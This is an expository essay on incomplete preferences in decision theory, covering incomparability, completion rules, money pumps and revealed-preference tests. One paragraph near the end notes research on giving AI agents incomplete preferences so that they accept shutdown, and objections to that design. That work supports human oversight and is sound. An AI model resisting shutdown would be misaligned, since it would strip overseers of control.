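# Indecisiveness and incomplete preferences as sources of inconsistent choice

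## What is an incomplete preference, and why might it make choices inconsistent?

In economics and decision theory, a person's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she either likes one better or likes both equally well. They are incomplete if she has no ranking for at least one pair. Most economic theory assumes completeness, yet people who face the same options twice often choose differently. One explanation is that they had no ranking of those options, so the choice they were forced to make did not reflect a preference. This possibility matters to anyone who infers preferences from choices, such as an economist judging whether a policy leaves people better off or the designer of a recommender system guessing what a customer wants.

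Suppose a woman has two job offers. Job A is at a law firm in the city where she lives and pays 60,000 a year. Job B is at a small museum abroad and pays less, but the work interests her more. She has read both contracts and talked to people in both places, and she cannot say that either job is better for her. Then the law firm adds 1,000 to its offer. She certainly prefers this improved offer, A+, to A, but she still cannot say whether A+ or B is better for her.

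### Indifference and incomparability

The formal definitions start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that A is at least as good as B for the person concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives the other relations from it. The person strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent, written A ∼ B, if both hold. If neither holds, A and B are incomparable for her. Completeness requires that at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold for every pair, which rules out incomparability. Transitivity separately requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A preference can be transitive but incomplete, as the job-seeker's is, since her only ranking is A+ ≻ A.

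People say "I can't decide" both when they are indifferent and when they find the options incomparable, and a single choice between A and B would not show which is true of the job-seeker. The small-improvement test can, at least in principle. Suppose she were indifferent between A and B. She prefers A+ to A, and A is at least as good as B, so by transitivity A+ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then by transitivity A would be at least as good as A+, which contradicts her preference for the extra 1,000. So if she were indifferent, she would strictly prefer A+ to B. She does not, so she is not indifferent between A and B. She does not prefer A to B either, because then she would also prefer A+ to B. If she is right that she does not prefer B to A, the two jobs are incomparable for her.

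According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa took it up in 1974. Philosophers later applied it to values rather than preferences, and Ruth Chang named it the "Small Improvement Argument".

This kind of incomparability still lets her compare the two jobs when the law firm's salary is high or low enough. If the law firm offered 100,000, she would take it, and at 35,000 she would leave for the museum. Between those figures is a range of salaries at which she cannot say which job she prefers. For an indifferent person, that range would shrink to a single salary. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure incompleteness by the width of such a range, although their options are gambles and sure sums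 of money rather than jobs.

The test assumes that indifference is transitive, which is open to doubt. The standard counterexample is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker counts as indifferent at every step, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the thousandth. The same might be true of jobs if the job-seeker fails to register differences in value below some threshold. B could lie between A and A+, too close to either for her to notice a difference, while A and A+ are just far enough apart for her to notice. She would then appear to have incomparable options when she only has coarse perception. But if the threshold is the same for every pair, this explanation fails for any improvement worth more than twice the threshold, because B would have to be noticeably different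 from A or A+. One can reply that the threshold is much larger when she compares a law firm with a museum than when she compares the law firm with the same firm plus a raise, but that seems to concede most of what the test was meant to show.

Doubts about completeness go back to the founders of modern utility theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked the reader to accept "for the moment" a person with "a clear intuition of preference" between any two events, as Cailloux and Destercke (2017) recall in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*. They also allowed that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to admit people who can neither name the better of two options nor call them equally desirable. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) built a utility theory without this assumption. In a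 passage that Karni and Vierø quote, he wrote that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms. He thought that it, like other axioms, fails to describe real life, but he also found it "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint". There is nothing obviously unreasonable about the woman with two job offers. Incomplete preferences are also often harmless, since a person who knows that she likes one of five objects best has no need to rank the other four.

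### What happens when she has to choose

The gap begins to matter when she must answer. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses the term "decisional inescapability" to mean that a person may have to choose whether or not she has finished judging the options. Experiments and surveys usually create this situation on purpose through a forced choice, in which the person must pick one of the options and cannot decline, postpone the decision or say "I don't know". People can often avoid or delay choosing outside the laboratory. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and went home with neither, though he would gladly have bought either one if it had been the only one in the shop.

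Suppose the job-seeker must choose between A and B. On Monday she takes A, perhaps because she has just had dinner with friends she would miss if she took B. On Thursday she gets the same offer and takes B. This reversal is the simplest form of stochastic choice, which means choosing different options from the same set on different occasions. Her ranking did not change between the two days, because she never ranked A against B.

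Cycles arise just as easily. Let her choose from each pair among the three offers:

- From A and B she takes A. They are incomparable, so nothing in her preference forbids it.
- From B and A+ she takes B. They are incomparable too.
- From A+ and A she takes A+, because she prefers it.

Suppose someone prefers A+ to A but cannot compare either with B. If she picks A over B and B over A+, an observer who treats each pick as a preference will record A+ ≻ A, A ≻ B and B ≻ A+, a cycle that violates transitivity. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives" (quoted by Costa-Gomes and colleagues). If the person in effect tosses a fair coin for each incomparable pair, this cycle occurs one time in four, and two successive choices between A and B differ half the time. Someone indifferent between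 A and B who tossed the same coin would also reverse herself half the time, but she would never produce the cycle, because she would always choose A+ over B.

A completion rule is the way a person with an incomplete preference arrives at a choice, and it need not involve chance. She may stay with whatever she already has, so that whether she works at the law firm or the museum, she turns down an offer from the other. Behavioural economists usually explain this attachment by letting preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different endowments as several people, so that many properties of preferences cannot be tested empirically and nobody can judge whether a decision left the person better or worse off. An unchanging but incomplete preference explains the same behaviour and lets economists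 treat her as one person whose welfare they can assess.

Whether such choices are irrational depends on the standard a choice has to meet. A person who optimizes picks an option that is at least as good as every other, but neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. Sen's alternative is maximization, which means choosing an option when no available option is better. If only A and B are available, a maximizer may choose either. If A+ is also available, she may choose A+ or B, but not A. She can therefore reverse her choice, and even complete the cycle above, without ever choosing an option when a better one is available.

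A series of such choices can still leave her worse off. Starting with A+, she might swap it for B, which is not worse, and later swap B for A, which is not worse than B. These two acceptable steps have lost her 1,000 a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with careers in law and music, and adds a final step in which the person pays to return to where she began. This differs from the classic "money pump", in which a stamp collector strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and so keeps paying ten cents for each exchange. The job-seeker has cyclic choices without cyclic preferences, and she could avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up. The philosopher John Broome does not think it inherently irrational to end up worse off in this way, provided that the person disowns the earlier decision when she makes the later one. He is puzzled by a person who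 endorses both at once. Others answer that constant switching defeats the point of a career, which rewards only those who stay with it.

### Why a ranking may be missing

The job-seeker may be unable to rank A and B because she doesn't know enough. Perhaps she has never lived abroad, or has no idea what the museum's director is like to work for. Or she may know all she needs and still find that her values conflict. One option offers interesting work, the other offers money and old friends, and she accepts no principle that tells her how to weigh them. Sen calls incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. A week's trial at the museum may resolve tentative incompleteness, while assertive incompleteness may remain however much research she does.

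The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences by how many ways the person could fill the gap. If there is exactly one way, her preference only seems incomplete, and she can discover it by observation or by thinking harder. If there is no way, the considerations may not be comparable on a single scale. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. If there are several ways, nothing determines beforehand which one she will settle on. This last case is easy to overlook, and it makes later choices harder to interpret. A job-seeker who comes back after a month with a firm preference for B may have discovered what she wanted all along, or she may have formed the preference during that month, and we cannot tell which from how firm her answer is.

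Economists who study choice under uncertainty divide the sources of incompleteness differently, into imprecise beliefs and imprecise tastes. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies. She may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill, a matter of belief, or how much risk she is willing to bear, a matter of taste. Similarly, the job-seeker may be unsure how likely the museum is to lose its funding, or may know the likelihood but be unsure about taking the risk. Formal models represent imprecise beliefs by a set of probabilities and imprecise tastes by a set of utility functions. Information can make a person's beliefs more precise, but it does not help if her difficulty lies in her tastes.

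A medical example in Karni and Vierø shows that the second kind of incompleteness, imprecise tastes, can arise with little uncertainty. One treatment promises a patient 20 more years of life at 70 percent quality, and the other promises 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality favors the first treatment, 14 to 13.5. The patient can understand this calculation and still have no preference, because it assumes a rate of exchange between length and quality of life that she may not accept. She might accept some rate after reflection, or she might find that no rate does justice to both. Imprecise tastes are therefore not quite the same as Sen's assertive incompleteness.

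Philosophers disagree about hard cases of this sort, though they usually ask whether one option really is better, and only indirectly what anyone prefers. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says that "incommensurable" has come to cover "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Joseph Raz considers a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a small improvement to one career does not make it better than the other. He takes this to show that neither career is better and that they are not equal, and concludes that they are incomparable. Chang agrees that neither is better and that they are not equal, but denies that they are incomparable. She argues that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was the more creative, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less gifted than the one before, starting with Michelangelo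 and ending with one plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and a small step along a single dimension should not destroy comparability, so he is comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang calls the two "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Broome holds instead that "better than" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it is indeterminate which of the three ordinary relations holds. His main argument rests on a principle about comparatives to which critics have produced many counterexamples, but his view does not depend on that argument alone. Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument* that the small improvement argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Whichever view of the options' value is right, the job-seeker may have no ranking of her two jobs, and a forced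 choice may then go either way.

### Other explanations of stochastic choice

A person who changes her answer may still have a complete preference. Cailloux and Destercke define preference in a way that nearly rules this out. On their account, someone prefers one option to another only if the attraction remains stable over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. This definition is testable, but it makes every unstable choice a case of incompleteness, so it cannot help anyone find out whether incompleteness causes the instability. The same behaviour has at least four other possible explanations, in all of which the person's preference is complete.

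She may make an error. She ranks B above A and takes A because she misread the contract or was not paying attention.

Her taste may fluctuate, so that she has a complete ranking at every moment, but her ranking on Thursday differs from her ranking on Monday. The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1969 of "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process", and thought that it occurred even without learning or any lasting change of taste.

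She may be indifferent, so that either job will do and nothing hangs on which one she names.

Or she may deliberately leave the choice to chance or mix her answers. This makes sense if she has a convex preference, a complete preference under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one.

The error view has a standard mathematical form, the Boltzmann model, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a utility u, a number that says how good the option is for the person. For two options, the probability that she chooses A over B is

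P(A over B) = exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])).

The parameter β, which is zero or greater, measures how reliably she follows her utilities. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she takes the better option almost every time. Her probability of choosing A depends on the difference in utility multiplied by β. It is 50 percent when this product is 0, about 73 percent when it is 1, and about 95 percent when it is 3. In this model, reversals are mistakes, which are common when the options are close in utility and rare when they are far apart. Two independent choices disagree about 39 percent of the time if she chooses A with probability 73 percent, and about 9 percent of the time if that probability is 95 percent.

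The model assumes completeness because any two utility numbers are either equal or unequal. If a person chooses A half the time and B half the time, the model implies that u(A) = u(B) for any β above zero. She must then choose A+ over B exactly as often as she chooses A+ over A, because the difference in utility is the same. But when the job-seeker is offered the same law firm with or without an extra 1,000, she takes the money every time, while her choice between A+ and B remains close to a toss-up, so no single β fits both. A defender of the error view can let β vary from pair to pair, on the plausible ground that it is easy to compare a job with itself plus a raise and hard to compare a law firm with a museum. The model then fits her choices, but only because it now includes a measure of how hard two options are to compare, which is very nearly what the theory of incomplete preferences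 was about.

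## How is an incomplete preference modelled, and what does its holder do when forced to choose?

Standard theory gives a person one utility function and one set of probabilities. To model an incomplete preference, economists usually give her several utility functions, several sets of probabilities, or both, and assume that she prefers one option to another only if it does better under all of them. Mandler (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences*, describes someone who finds several candidate rankings reasonable and commits only where they agree. The job-seeker might have one ranking that gives most weight to pay and another that favours interesting work. Both put A+ above A, since those offers differ only in pay. They disagree about A and B, and an extra 1,000 is too little to change that.

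### The unanimity rule

The formulas are easiest to state for gambles on a single event. Let π be the probability of the event and u a utility function for money. The expected utility of a gamble p is

E_π[u(p)] = π · u(payoff of p if the event happens) + (1 − π) · u(payoff of p if it does not).

A person with one π and one u can work out this number for every gamble, so she can rank any two. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped the completeness axiom. In his model she keeps a single utility function but has a set of probabilities Π:

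p ≽ q if and only if E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every π in Π.

The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not.

That covers imprecise beliefs. For imprecise tastes, Nielsen and Rigotti credit Aumann with the matching formula, which has one known probability and a set of utility functions U:

p ≽ q if and only if E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every u in U.

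They list Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) among the economists who later extended and clarified this approach. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, allow both sources at once:

p ≽ q if and only if E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every u in U and every π in Π.

If the sets of π and u have one member each, the model is ordinary expected utility and the preference is complete. If either set has more, the preference may leave some options unranked against each other, but it is still transitive. If, for every π and u, p does at least as well as q and q does at least as well as s, then p also does at least as well as s for every π and u.

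*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) shows how the single-source models are related. It assumes continuity and independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles in equal proportion with the same third gamble leaves a person's preference between them unchanged. Under these assumptions, a preference satisfies a partial form of completeness exactly when it fits at least one of the two models.

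### Two gambles that she cannot rank

Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Their gamble p pays $11 if it is a verb and $9 if not, while gamble r pays $2 if it is a verb and $14 if not. Suppose a woman is risk-neutral, meaning she values a gamble at its average payoff, and the probability she gives to a verb ranges from 1/4 to 1/2. This range is hypothetical but plausible, since ten of the 30 earlier words that the subjects saw were verbs.

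For her, p is worth 9 + 2π dollars and r is worth 14 − 12π dollars. If the probability π is 1/4, p is worth $9.50 and r is worth $11. If it is 1/2, p is worth $10 and r is worth $8. The two values are equal at π = 5/14, about 0.36, which lies inside her range. Neither gamble is therefore worth more at every probability in that range, so she finds them incomparable.

If both payoffs of p rise by $1, p is worth $10.50 at a probability of 1/4. That is still less than r, so she remains unable to rank the two gambles. The increase would have to be $1.50 for p to do at least as well as r at every probability in her range. For r to do at least as well as p throughout that range, its payoffs would have to rise by $2. Someone who was sure that the probability was 5/14 would be indifferent between the original gambles, and adding one cent to either would make that person prefer it.

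The width of a gap depends on the options. Karni and Vierø measure it by the range of sure sums that she cannot rank against a gamble. In the same example, this range runs from $9.50 to $10 for p and from $8 to $11 for r. Her beliefs are equally imprecise in both cases, but the range for r is six times as wide because r's payoff depends six times as much on the event.

Imprecise tastes can produce a gap even when the probability is known. Suppose she now knows that the chance of a verb is exactly 1/3 but is unsure how much risk to bear. Let her set U contain the risk-neutral function u(x) = x and the more cautious u(x) = ln x, both of which Nielsen and Rigotti used when choosing their gambles. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that is exactly as good as the gamble. The certainty equivalents are $9.67 for p and $10 for r under the risk-neutral function, and $9.62 and $7.32 under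 the logarithmic one. Again, neither gamble is better under both functions.

Subjects in the experiment resemble both versions. One put the chance of a verb anywhere between 40 and 80 percent, and the gambles this person could not rank were mostly those that such a range would leave unranked. Another reported being certain that the chance was 40 percent but still left 14 comparisons unranked. If that report is accurate, imprecise beliefs cannot explain the second person's answers.

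Suppose our gambler has both the range of probabilities and the two utility functions. Pairing each end of the range with each utility function gives four combinations, and three of them support p. Only the risk-neutral function with a probability of 1/4 supports r, but the gambles are still incomparable because the rule requires unanimity. A weakness of the model is that it cannot represent one probability in the set as much less credible than the others, so the size of the gap depends on the most extreme members the modeller includes.

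Indifference also almost disappears. If our risk-neutral gambler has a range of probabilities, she is indifferent between two gambles on the verb only if they are worth the same at every probability in the range, which requires identical payoffs. Mandler thinks this fits ordinary life. He imagines a couple choosing a film, each of whom claims to be indifferent and asks the other to decide. Such couples are common, although exact ties should be very rare in the textbook model of consumers. He concludes that they cannot rank the films and mistakenly call this indifference.

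*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) starts from the seemingly harmless principle that if someone prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The unanimity rule can violate this principle. Suppose one of her utility functions counts only apples and the other counts only oranges. She can have one apple and one orange for certain, or a coin toss that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 2 under each function and the sure bundle has 1, so the rule implies that she prefers the toss. But four apples and four oranges are each incomparable with the sure bundle, so she prefers the toss while knowing that she won't prefer either outcome to the bundle she turned down. The paper proves that the principle conflicts with independence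 whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Anyone who finds the principle compelling therefore has to give up independence, along with the usual sets of utility functions.

### Completion rules

A model that leaves two options unranked does not predict which one a person will choose when forced to. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, therefore give the decision maker two rankings. The incomplete ranking contains the preferences she could convince others are right, and the complete ranking contains the choices others could not convince her are wrong. They compare the two rankings to criminal and civil law. A criminal court acquits unless guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court has no such default and must find for one side. *Choices without preferences* (2025) makes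 a related distinction between evaluating the options and implementing a choice.

Completion rules belong to the second half of that division. Their predictions for our gambler differ, both before and after we add $1 to each payoff of p, an increase too small to make the gambles comparable.

| Completion rule | p or r | p plus $1, or r |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what she already has | Whichever she holds | Whichever she holds |
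| Toss a fair coin | p half the time | p plus $1 half the time |
| Follow a random signal | p 57% of the time | p plus $1 86% of the time |
| Compare the worst cases | p | p plus $1 |
| Settle on a probability of 1/3 and stick to it | r | p plus $1 |
| Choose only an option that beats all others | Neither | Neither |

Bewley proposed that she keep the status quo unless she prefers the alternative, which he called the inertia assumption. It predicts a gap between buying and selling prices. If our gambler owns r, she will sell it for no less than $11, the lowest sum that is at least as good as r at every probability in her range, but if she does not own it, she will pay at most $8. Behavioural economists usually explain such gaps by loss aversion, the idea that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In Mandler's account, she instead judges a proposed change by the candidate ranking least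 favourable to it, since a change that is better by that ranking is better by all the others.

In Masatlioglu and Ok's (2005) somewhat different version of inertia, a person considers leaving the status quo only for options that beat it on every one of several criteria, and then uses a complete ranking to choose among those. Both versions apply only when there is a status quo, so they don't predict what she will choose if an experimenter shows her p and r on a screen and she owns neither.

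She could then pick at random among the undominated options, which Sen's maximization permits. Maximization does not specify how often she should pick each one, so the fair coin in the table is an added assumption. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) offers a way to test whether a person maximizes in this sense even when an observer sees only some of her choices.

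If she decides by tossing a coin, adding money to p leaves her taking it half the time until the addition reaches $1.50, when she starts taking it every time. Choice changes more gradually in *Irresolute choice behavior* (Karni, 2024), where it depends on randomly drawn signals. In a simple case, the signal is a probability drawn uniformly from her range, and she acts on it as if it were her own. She takes r when the draw falls below 5/14, which happens three times in seven. Adding $1 to p lowers that threshold to 2/7, so she takes r only one time in seven.

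The frequencies therefore rise gradually, much as in the Boltzmann model, but here they reach 100 percent at $1.50. Cycles also become rarer. With independent draws, she chooses p over r and then r over the improved p about 8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when she flips a fair coin. A person with precise but fluctuating beliefs would produce the same frequencies, which is one reason choice data may not be enough to identify the rule.

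Gilboa and colleagues' complete ranking involves no randomness at all. A cautious person compares the lowest expected utility of each option:

choose p over q if and only if the minimum of E_π[u(p)] over Π is at least the minimum of E_π[u(q)] over Π.

The lowest value of p is $9.50 and the lowest value of r is $8, so she takes p every time she is asked. Adding $1 to r would not change her choice. An observer would wrongly conclude that her preference is complete, and he would not discover his mistake by repeating the question.

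The cautious ranking can treat two options as tied even when she strictly prefers one. If she must choose between gamble p and a sure $9.50, p is worth at least $9.50 at every probability in her range and more at all but one, so she prefers it by the unanimity rule. But the cautious ranking compares only worst cases, and p's worst case is also worth $9.50, so it treats the two as tied. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) explains that this is hard to fix, because any complete ranking that respects every strict preference in the incomplete one must violate a standard continuity axiom, which roughly forbids sudden jumps in how a person ranks gambles.

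Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) applied the same caution to imprecise tastes. Their decision maker works out a gamble's certainty equivalent under each utility function in her set and judges the gamble by the lowest. She compares amounts of money because utility numbers from different functions have no common scale. With a known probability of 1/3, p is worth $9.62 by this rule and r $7.32, so she takes p. A sure sum has the same value under every utility function, so the rule does not lower its value, and a person who follows the rule tends to favour sure sums over gambles.

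She might also fill the gap arbitrarily but coherently. *Choices without preferences* argues that such a policy can implement an incomplete preference effectively. The gambler could settle on 1/3 and act on it from then on. She would take r over p, since r is then worth $10 and p $9.67, but she would take p if it paid $1 more. Another person with exactly the same range could settle on 2/5 and take p from the start. Both would look decided, and they would choose differently even though their preferences are the same.

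Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, lets the person walk away instead. From a menu A she chooses

C(A) = {x in A : x ≽ y for every y in A},

and if no option meets this condition she defers. She takes p if it is the only gamble on offer, and likewise r, but from the pair she takes neither. If a third gamble pays $14 either way, she takes that one, because it is at least as good as both of the others.

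Gerasimou proves that a person follows this rule for some transitive, possibly incomplete preference exactly when her choices meet four conditions:

- She accepts any option that is the only one available.
- If she chooses x and rejects y from one menu, she never chooses y from a menu that contains x.
- If she chooses x from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- If she chooses x from a menu that contains y, and chooses y from another menu, she chooses x from the two menus combined.

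These conditions govern her choices whenever she picks something, so those choices never contradict each other. But deferring may still leave her worse off. Gerasimou compares someone who already has an insurance policy with someone who has none. If both find the new policies hard to compare and do nothing, the first keeps a policy and the second stays uninsured, which may be worse than having any of the new policies. He cites Luce (1998), who found that people sometimes defer because they expect to regret a bad choice and blame themselves for it. The rule doesn't cover forced choices, where an experimenter has removed the option of taking neither. Someone who normally defers must then fall back on one of the other rules.

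### The money pump and the need for memory

Freely swapping incomparable options can cost our gambler money, just as it could cost the job-seeker part of her salary. Suppose the gambler owns the improved p, which pays $12 if the word is a verb and $10 if it is not. If she swaps it with a trader for r, and then swaps r for the original p, she ends up $1 worse off whether or not the word is a verb. The trader can then charge her up to a dollar to exchange the original p for the improved one, and repeat the swaps.

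Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses sequences of trades to separate indifference from incompleteness, which look alike in a single choice. Trading between options that she cannot rank may leave a person with a worse outcome, which never happens when she ranks the options as equal.

Philosophers use the money pump to argue that a preference is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the method as looking for a situation in which an otherwise rational person would end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew beforehand which decisions she would face. This works well against cyclic preferences like the stamp collector's, because he has a reason to accept every exchange. The argument is weaker against incomplete preferences, because the gambler has no reason to accept or refuse either swap. It shows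 that she might lose money, but not that her preferences would make her lose it.

Mandler has argued since *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) that she can refuse. According to *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler, 2025), people protect themselves from harm if they keep the status quo until someone offers them something unambiguously better. If she follows this rule, she declines r at the start and the trader's scheme fails. Every exchange she accepts is an improvement, and because her preference is transitive, she never ends up with anything worse than she began with. Her choices will still look intransitive to an observer, because she keeps r when she owns r and keeps p when she owns p. Mandler thinks economists have mistaken a sensible precaution for a bias.

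He makes the stronger claim that she will never end up with something worse than she could have got by trading differently. This holds if the offers arrive in a fixed order that doesn't depend on what she accepts. Suppose she turned down some option y and finished with a gamble worse than y. What she held when y was offered was no better than that gamble, so y was better than both, and she would have accepted it.

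But the claim can fail if later offers depend on earlier choices. Suppose she holds p, and tomorrow everyone who holds r will receive an extra $3 on both payoffs. If she keeps p today, she misses out on r plus $3, which is better than p at every probability in her range. To avoid that loss, she has to treat today's offer as a step towards the better gamble.

Someone who keeps the status quo doesn't need to remember her past choices, because everything she has traded away is worse than the gamble she now holds. The drawback is that she can never swap p for r just to try something different.

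If she wants that freedom, she has to remember what she has given up. When she holds r and the trader offers her p, accepting completes the losing sequence if she traded the improved p for r, but does no harm if she has owned r from the beginning. Her holdings, her preferences and the offer are the same in both cases, so she can distinguish them only by remembering the improved p. She can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has given up.

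Refusing p because of the improved p, which is no longer available, does not leave her worse off by her own standards, since p is not better than r. Her history only settles a choice that her preferences left open. One may object that the improved p should have no bearing on that choice, and the refusal does resemble the sunk cost effect, in which people let expenses they cannot recover influence what they do next. *Choices without preferences* includes that effect among the apparent anomalies that a rational analysis of incomplete preferences can explain.

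The same dispute has arisen over the design of artificial agents. Elliott Thornley proposed giving an agent incomplete preferences so that it would willingly shut down when someone pressed a button. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that incomplete preferences would make the agent follow strictly dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a 2023 forum post, responds with theorems showing that an agent with incomplete preferences need not follow such strategies.

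A person does not need memory or foresight when the outcome of one choice does not carry over to the next. Nielsen and Rigotti paid each subject for at most one randomly selected decision. In the forced-choice part of their experiment, a subject could therefore choose p over r and r over an improved p without losing money by making both choices. Experiments that pay subjects this way give people with incomplete preferences no financial reason to make their choices consistent with one another.

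## Can indecision be told apart from indifference and error in choice data alone?

Some economists would say there is nothing to tell apart, because they define preference as whatever choice reveals. If the job-seeker takes the law firm's offer when she could have had the museum's, then by this definition she likes it at least as much, however torn she feels. Since a person facing a forced choice always takes something, her preference is always complete, and incompleteness has no observable meaning. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, describe this as a common belief in economics and argue against it.

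The objection is circular. As Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, choosing x over y straightforwardly reveals a weak preference for x only if we already assume completeness. Someone who cannot rank the two will also take one of them when she has to. The definition can also require giving up transitivity. The job-seeker may take A over B, B over A+ and A+ over A. An objector can call her preferences complete but cyclic, but he then gives up transitivity and, with it, the idea that her choices reveal a ranking. Whether a complete and transitive ranking could lie behind a set of choices is an empirical question, and for some sets none could.

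### Comparing both options with a third

Eliaz and Ok work with a record of every option a person would be willing to take from each menu, not just the one she takes. Offered A and B, the job-seeker would take either, and the same is true of A+ and B. From A and A+ she would take only A+, and from all three she would take A+ or B.

The usual test of such a record is the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. An option x is "revealed at least as good as" y if she would take x from some menu that contains y. WARP requires that if x is on a menu and is revealed at least as good as *some* option she would take from it, then she would take x from it too. A record that covers every menu satisfies WARP exactly when a complete and transitive ranking explains it. The job-seeker's record violates WARP. She would take A when the alternative is B, and she would take B from all three. WARP therefore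 implies that she would take A from all three, but she would not, because A+ is there.

Eliaz and Ok replace "some" with "every" and call the result the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority, or WARNI. It requires her to choose A only if A is revealed at least as good as both B and A+. She never takes A when she could have A+, so rejecting A is consistent with WARNI. In the terms of Lombardi (2010), in *What kind of preference maximization does the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority characterize?*, each option she rejects is dominated by one she would take.

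WARNI allows options to be incomparable, but she would choose either A or B from that pair, as an indifferent person would. Her choices involving a third option can reveal the difference. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer anything better than one to the other as well, but she prefers A+ only to A. This is the small-improvement test applied to behaviour, so the observer does not have to ask her how she feels. The third option need not be an improved version of either job, as long as she has a settled ranking between it and one of them but not the other.

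Ribeiro (2016), in *Preordens regulares e indiferença comportamental*, calls such a third option the "proof" that two options are incomparable. He shows that an incomplete preference can always be replaced by one in which pairs without such a proof are tied, and that the replacement explains exactly the same choices. Indifference is therefore the default in this method. An observer who only ever offers A and B will class them as tied, even if the job-seeker agonizes over them every time. The observer can usually avoid this by adding a raise to one of the offers, but a finding of indifference may just mean that the observer chose the menus badly.

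Ribeiro also argues that WARNI is more restrictive than maximizing an incomplete preference, though only when the menu is infinite. Suppose the job-seeker can have the museum job or the law-firm job at any salary below 60,000. Every law-firm offer has a slightly better one above it, so the museum job is the only option with no better alternative. But she cannot rank the museum job against the law-firm job at 59,999, so WARNI would require her to be willing to take that offer too.

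Eliaz and Ok suggest that their theory may also account for preference reversals, in which people choose a fairly safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. If the two bets are incomparable, a person's choice between them need not agree with her prices.

### Replacing willingness with frequency

A forced choice shows which option a person picked, but not which others she would have accepted. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, address this problem using choice frequencies. When a person faces the same menu many times, we can count any option she picks at least once as acceptable to her.

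Her choice frequencies are "induced by indifference" if there is a complete and transitive preference such that, from every menu, the options she sometimes picks are exactly those that are at least as good as everything else on it. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that this is equivalent to two axioms:

- **Stochastic Chernoff axiom.** If she sometimes picks x from a menu, she sometimes picks it from any smaller menu that still contains it.
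- **Stochastic β-axiom.** If x is on a menu, and she sometimes picks x over *some* option that she sometimes picks from that menu, then she sometimes picks x from it.

Her frequencies are "induced by lack of strict preference" if there is a transitive but possibly incomplete preference such that the options she sometimes picks are exactly those that nothing else on the menu beats. The Chernoff axiom stays, but the Stochastic Condorcet axiom replaces the β-axiom. The wording is the same except that she must sometimes pick x over *every* option she sometimes picks from the menu. The same change turns WARP into WARNI.

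If the frequencies meet these conditions, choices from pairs are enough to work out her preference. She prefers x to y if she picks x every time. If she sometimes picks x and sometimes y, she is indifferent between them when every third option that always beats one also always beats the other, and every third option that always loses to one also always loses to the other. If some third option always beats, or always loses to, only one of them, x and y are incomparable.

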